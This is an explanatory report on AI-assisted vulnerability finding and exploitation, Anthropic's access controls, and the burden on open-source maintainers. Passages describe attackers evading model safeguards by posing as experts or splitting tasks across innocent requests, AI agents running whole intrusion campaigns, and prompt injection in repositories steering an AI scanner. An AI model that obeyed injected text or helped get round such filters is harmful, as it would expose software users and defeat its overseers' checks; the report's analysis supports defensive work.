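The time between a patch and the first attack was shrinking before AI models could do much of this work. Google's average for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch.

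The average can be negative even if attackers usually strike after a patch is released. If they began using four flaws five days after each was patched and a fifth flaw 55 days before its patch, the average would be (4 × 5 − 55) ÷ 5 = −7 days. A few zero-days that attackers used for a long time before a patch could have the same effect on the real figure.

Kutscher, of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Exploits were the most common way in, but they accounted for only 32% of intrusions.

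Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) also found that exploitation was speeding up before this year. It counted 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. Even so, attackers used only 0.8% of the serious flaws disclosed in 2025, so attacks don't rise in proportion to the number of known flaws.

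By the third quarter of 2026, 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure, according to Rapid7 figures reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). Compared with Moody's median of 87 days, this suggests that many attacks begin long before a typical organisation has installed the fix.

AI now appears to be part of the cause. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit software flaws, and which types they discover.

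### Criminals who find flaws with AI

In May, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Several criminal groups had planned to use it on a large scale.

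Google was highly confident that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit code had the tidy layout and abundant explanations typical of a language model, and it included a made-up severity score. This is good circumstantial evidence that a model helped write the exploit, but weaker evidence that one helped find the flaw. Google also pointed to the type of flaw. It came from a mistaken assumption the developer had made about whom to trust, which conventional scanners tend to miss and language models can detect. Anthropic sells Claude Security partly on its ability to find such flaws.

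Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably interfered too. The tool's developers have issued a patch.

Government hackers are also interested. Google saw a group called APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with an add-on for Claude Code that contains material from over 85,000 past vulnerabilities and helps a model look for logic flaws.

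By late summer, AI agents were carrying out whole attacks. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) summarises an investigation by GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet. On 31 August, one person used a few hundred agents to attack a print-management program. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days and broke into a first victim in under four hours. GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries.

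The agents in that campaign exploited published flaws faster than the victims installed the fixes, so a scanner that found more flaws wouldn't have helped those schools.

In October two critical flaws in PHP leaked before their patch was ready. Amazon's decoy servers, set up to attract attackers, recorded attempts to exploit the flaws 12 hours before the fix and four days before the official disclosure. Ezra and Zhang write for an investment firm, but their facts come from GreyNoise and Amazon. In November *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Google had seen criminals and state-backed groups adopt multi-agent systems to speed up their intrusions.

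### Whether either side gains

CSIS predicted that tools such as Claude Code Security would speed up both attackers and defenders and give neither a decisive advantage. The prediction that both would speed up looks right so far. Mozilla used Mythos to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and a few months later a freely available model could turn Mozilla's fixes into exploits.

The second half is harder to judge, because the overall balance could stay the same while some organizations gain a lot and others lose a lot. A company that scans its private code and deploys a fix the same afternoon is probably safer than it was in 2025, while a school that depends on other people's software and updates it once a term is probably in more danger. Ament and colleagues seem wise to make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance.

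Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. That view dates from when an expert needed days or weeks to turn a report into an exploit. It may still be right, but the benefit now depends much more on how quickly people install the fix.

### What access limits can achieve

Anthropic has used five kinds of limit since February to keep the ability away from attackers.

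Only approved customers and open-source maintainers could join the February preview. This let Anthropic know who was using the scanner, but it did little to keep the ability from attackers, because Anthropic already sold Opus 4.6, the model that had found the 500 flaws. Restricting the model itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is a stronger measure, but it can also fail. The encyclopedia article *Claude Mythos* cites a Bloomberg report that several unauthorised users gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

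Claude Security's terms allow customers to scan only code that they or their company own and have the rights to scan. The plugin's rule also allows scanning code the user has permission to test. These terms give Anthropic grounds to remove a customer who breaks them, but they won't deter a criminal. Connecting a repository proves only that the customer can read the code.

**Filters on requests.** Separate AI systems called classifiers examine requests to Claude and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic published the most detailed account of them for Claude Fable 5, which sorts requests into four categories:

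| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a system by breaking into it, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
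| Benign use | Writing secure code, fixing known flaws, investigating an attack | Allow |

Finding flaws appears in two rows because Anthropic thinks defenders need it too much for it to be blocked altogether. Exploits are less useful to defenders, and an attacker can sometimes build one from a public report or a patch, so Anthropic blocks the model from generating them automatically.

The filters also block some harmless requests. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which catches more attackers but also interrupts more defenders. A filter can't detect who is asking or whether they have permission. Google has seen attackers pose as security experts to get help from its Gemini model, and other attackers buy anonymous access to premium models through middlemen.

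An attacker may also spread a job over many requests that each look innocent. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default so that it can monitor for misuse. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system, now in public beta, for customers who don't allow this. It looks for misuse spread across requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

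**Checks on users.** According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the program that loosens these filters for vetted professionals has had three tiers since October:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as confirming flaws and analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply, including open-source maintainers, and must prove their identity with an official photo ID.
- **Red Team Access** adds exploit development and authorised break-in tests. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 approved users each.
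- **Specialized Access** is for authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

Every tier still forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. The program's greatest benefit is probably that it replaces some of the guesswork in filtering with evidence about the user. It can't guarantee that an approved user is honest or that nobody will steal the user's account. To reduce the second risk, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived access keys for Defense Access from 15 December, because a thief could keep using a stolen one.

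Customers of the hosted product receive only Mythos's findings, so they can't ask it to write an exploit or plan an attack. This restriction protects less against the misuse of simple flaws, because the finding about the shop's order page already contains everything a thief needs. The rule about whose code a customer may scan therefore matters more for a simple flaw like the shop's than for a complicated memory flaw.

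### Models that anyone can download

These limits do not apply to other developers' models. *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had given its Astra model the company's highest rating for cybersecurity risk. The rating applies to a model that can independently find and exploit zero-days across many well-defended systems. OpenAI can at least restrict its own model, as Anthropic does.

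Developers of open-weight models give up most of that control. Anyone who downloads the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model on their own computers. The developer then can't suspend the user's account, read their requests or make them keep a filter. GLM 5.3 is open-weight, and the agents that broke into the 395 organisations also ran on a cheap open-weight model.

Companies that run an open-weight model for customers could still apply filters. In the Firefox experiment, however, none of the providers, including GLM's developer, Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, but their actions were otherwise indistinguishable from a real attacker's.

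Open-weight models also affect which abilities are worth blocking. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. Tricking a model into finding it just before then would have been a severe breach of the model's safeguards. The same breach today would not help an attacker, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By this reasoning, as freely available models improve, there are fewer abilities that Anthropic can usefully withhold.

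The limits on Mythos therefore mostly give defenders more time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released GLM 5.3 in August. GLM hasn't been shown to match Mythos, and its failure against Chrome is a reason for caution in comparing the two. Still, a four-month head start is uncomfortably short for organisations that take three months to install a patch.

Some supporters of open models are reconsidering their position. Lambert (2026) wrote *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after "Black October", a run of critical disclosures that included the PHP flaws. He thought this was when the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. He also saw the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people were helping to repair the internet.

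### Risks that the scanner brings with it

Attackers can target a scanner that uses a language model to read code. Text in a repository may contain instructions meant for the model, a technique called prompt injection, which could make the scanner miss a flaw that someone had planted. CSIS cites research in which such attacks on AI coding assistants often succeeded and many defences stopped fewer than half of the sophisticated ones.

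The danger is greater if the scanner can do more than read. Anthropic warns that a pull request able to steer the plugin's scan in GitHub Actions can also make the scanner run code and send model requests at the account owner's expense. Anthropic advises companies to create a credential used only for this job, which limits what an attacker could do with the credential.

Drafting a threat model with the plugin can leak information. If users let Claude search their company's documents and messages, its search terms leave their computer and can include words from an earlier security report.

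The results need protection too, because a report lists unfixed flaws and explains how to attack them. In a public repository, the plugin's review of a pull request, the job summary and the report that GitHub stores can each reveal a live vulnerability to everyone. Anthropic tells users who want to keep findings private to run the scan in their own session.

A private scan leaves a folder of results on the user's computer. The plugin adds a file that makes Git ignore the folder, so users don't commit it by accident. Some tools that package or deploy software don't read that file, so a careless release could include the results. Anthropic advises moving the folder elsewhere before a release.

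In the hosted product, people may be able to read findings about code they can't see. If a project's owner leaves the company, the project passes to a colleague, who can read its findings even for repositories they can't open on GitHub. When Anthropic moved customers to the new version, members with permission to view all projects also gained access to findings in projects that had been private. A company that limits access to its payment code should therefore check separately who can read the list of flaws in it.

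## What AI bug-finding means for open-source maintainers

A company that scans its own code with Claude Security decides when to scan and who sees the findings, but open-source maintainers don't have that control. Anyone can run a model on their code and send them the results, or keep the results private and use them to attack the software's users.

The online shop's programmers didn't write the library that connects their program to the database. They downloaded it, as thousands of other companies may have done, and one flaw in it could expose them all. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) points out that open-source code sits deep inside business systems, cloud services and even security tools. Yet the library's maintainers may be one or two volunteers with other jobs. The shop doesn't pay them, and they have no obligation to it because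 open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty.

Accurate reports can take more of a volunteer's time than false ones. If a maintainer has five hours a week and each report takes two hours to check, twenty false reports take eight weeks. If each real flaw then takes six more hours to fix, test and release, twenty real reports take 32 weeks. Fixing real flaws is worth the time, but a more accurate scanner doesn't reduce the maintainer's workload.

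### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure begins with a private report to the maintainers, who reproduce the flaw, decide how serious it is, write a patch and release a new version. They may also publish an advisory or request a CVE. The finder normally publishes the technical details last, so that users have time to install the fix.

Most finders give maintainers a deadline to fix a flaw and publish the flaw when the deadline passes, even if there is no patch. This puts pressure on maintainers who might otherwise leave it unfixed. Attackers may also find the flaw before it is published, and users who haven't heard of it can't protect themselves.

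The usual deadline for fixing a reported flaw is 90 days. According to *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026), Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had a "90 + 30" policy from 2021. Vendors had 90 days to fix a flaw, and users had another 30 to install the fix before Google published the details.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows 90 days, though only for flaws Anthropic reports before January 2027, and it adds some commitments that matter to small projects. A person normally confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic states in the report that AI found the flaw and includes a suggested patch if there is one. Before sending many findings to one project, it tries to agree on a pace the maintainers can sustain. It generally accepts the maintainers' severity rating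 when they disagree with its own. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, but if attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

### The complaint about the 500 flaws

In February The Register published criticism that maintainers had fixed only two or three of the 500 flaws Anthropic had reported, and that none had a CVE. A message posted a few hours before Claude Code Security launched, *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (Malcolm, 2026), shows how little outsiders could check. Malcolm matched Anthropic's three published examples to their fixes, but found no CVE for any of them, and only CGIF's fix was in a release. Malcolm wondered whether the maintainers disagreed with Anthropic about how much the flaws mattered, and whether the other flaws lacked CVEs too.

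"Two or three out of 500" is probably the number of fixes that outsiders could see. Anthropic was keeping the rest private, and TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code* reports that at the launch the company was still working through triage and disclosure with maintainers. Anthropic had announced the 500 flaws only 15 days earlier, so few of the 90-day deadlines could have passed. A missing CVE is also only weak evidence that a flaw isn't real, because some projects fix flaws without publishing an advisory.

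In *Re*, a reply to Malcolm, Schwartz (2026) quoted the explanation that accompanied OpenSC's change. The explanation described `strcat`, the function Claude had flagged, as "a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs" and proposed replacing it with a "safe" alternative (quotation marks in the original). Schwartz took this to mean that the maintainers thought the change was pointless and made it only to stop the reports.

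That is one reader's interpretation of two sentences, and Claude may still have found a real overflow. But if Schwartz is right, even a fix doesn't prove that the maintainers accepted the finding. (OpenSC did later get a CVE for a different flaw that Claude found, with a low severity rating.)

The security consultancy SRLabs thought Malcolm had asked the right question. Its *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* argues that the number of flaws found doesn't measure security. Users are safer only after maintainers accept a report, merge a fix and release it, and users install it.

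### From 23,019 candidates to 97 fixes

On 22 May, Anthropic began publishing counts for some of those steps, covering flaws Mythos Preview had found in open-source software. By then, it had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and 281 had received reports. The November figures also include findings from other Claude models.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
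| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Findings the firms judged real | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Total reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| – after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| – without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 (91% of reports) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Reported flaws that maintainers fixed | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4%) |

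Anthropic's dashboard lists these flaws as "disclosed", which can be misleading. Coopersmith (2026) notes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that this means Anthropic told the maintainers, not the public. The 97 fixes are unrelated to the 97 OSS Scanner findings that penetration testers checked in October.

According to the main figures from May, the firms reviewed 8.3% of the 23,019 candidates and judged 90.8% of those real. The number of bugs Anthropic reported was 92.5% of the number judged real. Maintainers fixed 97 of the reported bugs, or 6.1%, which is equal to 0.42% of the number of candidates.

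The 0.42% figure is close to meaningless as a success rate because it mostly measures how far Anthropic had got through its own list of candidates. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Nobody outside Anthropic had looked at 21,119 of them. Maintainers had heard about only 1,596, and they can't fix a flaw they haven't heard about. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often Claude was right or how well maintainers responded.

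The stages also aren't a true funnel, because many findings were reported without being validated first. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* separates the 467 findings that Anthropic validated before reporting from the 1,129 it sent unvalidated. The 92.5% therefore combines reports that arrived by two different routes. Only the 467 had been reviewed, equal to 27% of the findings judged real.

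The 6.1% is fairer to maintainers, but it was measured too early. About three weeks after the dashboard appeared, Garrity counted only ten unpublished findings that were past the 90-day deadline, so in May hardly any maintainers had reached it. A proper fix rate would be the share of all reports sent in one month that maintainers had fixed 90 days later.

#### What changed by November

In early October the dashboard listed 29,439 candidates, of which the firms had reviewed 6,123. A month later it listed 8,527 more, but the firms had reviewed only another 253. The backlog had grown from 21,119 in May to 31,590. In June, when it was smaller, Garrity had estimated that it would take about 2.4 years to clear.

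Maintainers are falling behind as well. Between 22 May and 2 November, reports rose by about 149 a week and fixes by about 23. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged dropped from 91% to 71%. That may be partly because many reports were new, but it is also consistent with maintainers getting more than they could read. The comparison with May isn't exact, because Anthropic has since removed many duplicates from its totals.

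The fix rate doubled to 12.4%, but 4,458 reported flaws still had no known fix. The dashboard also counts a flaw as fixed whether or not users have installed the patch.

By November the findings had received 230 CVEs and 503 advisories on GitHub, though some had both. The combined total of 733 can exceed the number of fixes because it includes findings without a patch. The CVEs and advisories largely resolve the February complaint about missing CVEs, at least for Anthropic's later work.

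#### The rate nobody has published

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argued that Anthropic had left out the most useful number, how many false alarms Mythos produces before anyone filters them. Without that number, it said, we can't tell whether the examples Anthropic showed are typical. It cited independent tests in which similar models found nearly every real bug but also invented plausible ones in code that was already correct.

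According to Help Net Security, the software supply-chain company Echo warned that the findings sent for review were probably not a random selection, so the 94.2% in the table may describe mainly the best candidates. Anthropic says it prioritizes findings rated critical or high, which supports Echo's point. The October check of OSS Scanner came closer to measuring raw output, but it also covered only the two highest ratings.

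Anthropic could estimate the share of real flaws in the backlog to within about five percentage points by having the firms check 400 candidates chosen at random. This would take fairly little work, since the firms have already reviewed almost 16 times that many.

Anthropic also lets outsiders check that a finding hasn't been rewritten since it was recorded. Its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) includes a ledger with a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one letter of the document gives a different code. When Anthropic eventually publishes the finding, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. This protects well against backdated or embellished claims, but it doesn't show how many other findings were wrong.

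### What maintainers think of the reports

Maintainers had good reason to distrust AI reports. People hoping for a reward had been pasting unchecked output from language models into bug reports. In January 2026 the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports. According to SRLabs, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wanted to reduce the number of poor reports and the work of checking them.

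Because of the flood, the curl project also had to spend time on how it received reports, which doesn't itself fix flaws. It tried GitHub's private advisory system, then announced on 25 February that it was going back to HackerOne, a platform for handling vulnerability reports. The maintainers wanted to keep reports private without notifications leaking the details, ban people who abused the system, and publish invalid reports clearly marked as invalid.

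Several projects have since had better experiences. Anthropic argues that maintainers have gone from receiving "mostly slop" to high-quality reports, linking to Stenberg's blog for the slop and a Linux kernel mailing list for the improvement. The published CVEs are firmer evidence than a message Anthropic selected. They include two Linux kernel flaws that let an ordinary user gain greater privileges, and one flaw in the database PostgreSQL that someone could trigger before logging in.

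Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whom Pogorelec quotes, gave the strongest praise. He called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" but said Anthropic's were as good as those from people and sometimes better, even when they were raw model output. He said a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer" because an engineer can verify it immediately. A lone volunteer might find the same report harder to act on than OpenSSL would, since OpenSSL has a company behind it.

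Others doubt that the people who run the models will keep doing the checking. In April, the news site LWN published *Firefox* (2026), a short item about the 271 flaws Mythos had found in Firefox, and readers argued over it for days in the comments. One asked how many false reports Mozilla had needed to discard, since 271 real bugs out of 27,100 claims would be much less impressive. Another, jmalcolm, replied that an AI able to find a flaw should verify it too, and saw no reason for "pushing the work of verification on to us".

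Arapov and jmalcolm both want reports they can test. SRLabs recommends that nobody have to work on a finding until it comes with a small program that reproduces the flaw, a failing test, or an argument showing how untrusted data reaches a sensitive operation. A project could apply that rule to reports from people as well.

A demonstration still doesn't show whether the flaw matters. Mythos gave a critical rating to a flaw in Temporal, which runs long, multi-step jobs for other software. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Working that out took knowledge of how people run Temporal, which often only a maintainer has.

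AI bug reports also overlap. Garrity found several cases in which a project had apparently released a fix before Anthropic reported the flaw. In a similar case, the start-up AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. As more people run capable models on the same public code, maintainers will probably receive several reports of the same flaw.

### OSS Scanner: faster reports, no human review

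Anthropic's reviewers were the bottleneck, so on 8 October it offered maintainers OSS Scanner, which runs free scans with its strongest models and without human review.

Anthropic uses much the same entry criteria as OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source projects. Established projects have a better chance of acceptance if they handle data from strangers on the internet or if many other projects depend on them. Anthropic also considers a project's age, how often it changes and how widely people use it. New projects don't usually qualify, and neither do copies of existing ones unless they have become distinct.

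A core maintainer applies through the scanner's GitHub repository. After the first scan, the project receives a batch of reports by email, each explaining a suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, when possible, how to fix it. Later scans look for new flaws and ones earlier scans missed. How often they run depends partly on demand and on how widely people use the project.

Maintainers can tell the scanner what to test, which inputs to treat as hostile, how to rate severity and what sort of patch they prefer. This works much like the threat model in Claude Security and should help with the kind of mistake Mythos made about Temporal. Projects can pause the reports, or leave and go back to getting only reviewed ones.

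Anthropic says it built the scanner for projects that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and want more, not for the many that are already overwhelmed. That is sensible, since getting unchecked findings faster doesn't help an overwhelmed volunteer. But the projects with the least help still depend on the slower, reviewed reports, and the reviewers have 31,590 candidates waiting.

OSS Scanner also differs from Claude Security in who does the work after a scan. A Claude Security customer pays to scan its own code, and its own staff deal with the findings. With OSS Scanner, Anthropic pays for the scan, and the maintainers, who have agreed to this, check the findings. The ban on using Claude Security to scan outside open-source projects may spare maintainers from receiving reports on the same library from hundreds of companies. It also means that the shop can't use Claude Security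 to check the database library it relies on.

### Shorter deadlines

On 16 November Anthropic announced that maintainers would have much less time to fix reported flaws. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the old deadlines assumed that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon. Models can now help write fixes, and Anthropic says it is seeing others find the same flaws more often.

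| Situation | Flaws reported before 1 January 2027 | Flaws reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Any other severity | 90 days | 45 days |
| No reply, so Anthropic turns to an outside coordinator | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

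The volunteer with five hours a week has about 64 hours in 90 days, enough to deal with eight real flaws, and about 21 hours in 30 days, enough for two.

Google is moving in the same direction more slowly. Since 13 November, Project Zero has published every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with no extra 30 days for users to install the fix. The deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich says attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding details after a patch gives users a false sense of secrecy. Her team also finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

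Google chose to shorten its deadline gradually after consulting the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. They warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws while vendors sped up their processes. Some vendors might also decide the deadline was impossible and stop trying to meet it, or fix minor flaws that had a deadline before serious ones that didn't. These worries apply at least as strongly to volunteers, yet Anthropic is cutting its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30 in one step.

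Google's policy also gives every flaw the same deadline regardless of severity, reasoning that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic's gives less serious flaws 15 more days. Anthropic usually accepts the maintainers' rating, so a project that rates a flaw medium instead of high would presumably get the longer deadline. This gives maintainers a small incentive to rate flaws low.

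Anthropic will negotiate a different timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. It does not list a shortage of volunteers as a reason to negotiate, but maintainers can still ask for the 14-day extension, and Anthropic reserves the right to adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances.

Anthropic has been lenient so far. It held back an unspecified number of reports on serious flaws after their 90 days had run out, and in November it gave those maintainers another 30 days before publication. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) points out that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new 30-day one. Publishing them would probably have helped attackers more than users, so the leniency was reasonable. But if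 maintainers couldn't fix them in 90 days, there is little reason to expect they could have done it in 30.

The new deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. Pogorelec reported in October that such findings had no mandatory deadline, and that a 90-day period might begin if Anthropic later validated a finding. Anthropic hasn't said whether it will shorten that period too.

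### What help is on offer

Anthropic promises to keep sending guidance with each report, and a patch where it can. A correct patch could save a maintainer several hours, but AI-written patches for difficult flaws are often wrong. Eligible maintainers and contributors can also apply for six free months of Claude Ultra, an Anthropic subscription.

All of this comes from models, and it helps a maintainer who has time to use it, for instance to draft a fix or sort duplicates from new reports. It doesn't pay anyone to review the fix, test it on old versions or answer users when an update breaks something. Even companies with security staff have this problem. When Echo surveyed more than 80 senior US security leaders in July, 37% said the biggest barrier to a safer software supply chain was finding more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Only 11% planned to spend next on more scanning.

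It is also unclear how long free scanning will last. One LWN reader asked when the AI companies would stop offering it. Another expected them to continue indefinitely for a limited set of projects, because it is good publicity and they would choose software they use themselves. If so, the maintainers of a small library that no AI company uses would have to find its flaws some other way or wait for someone else to report them.
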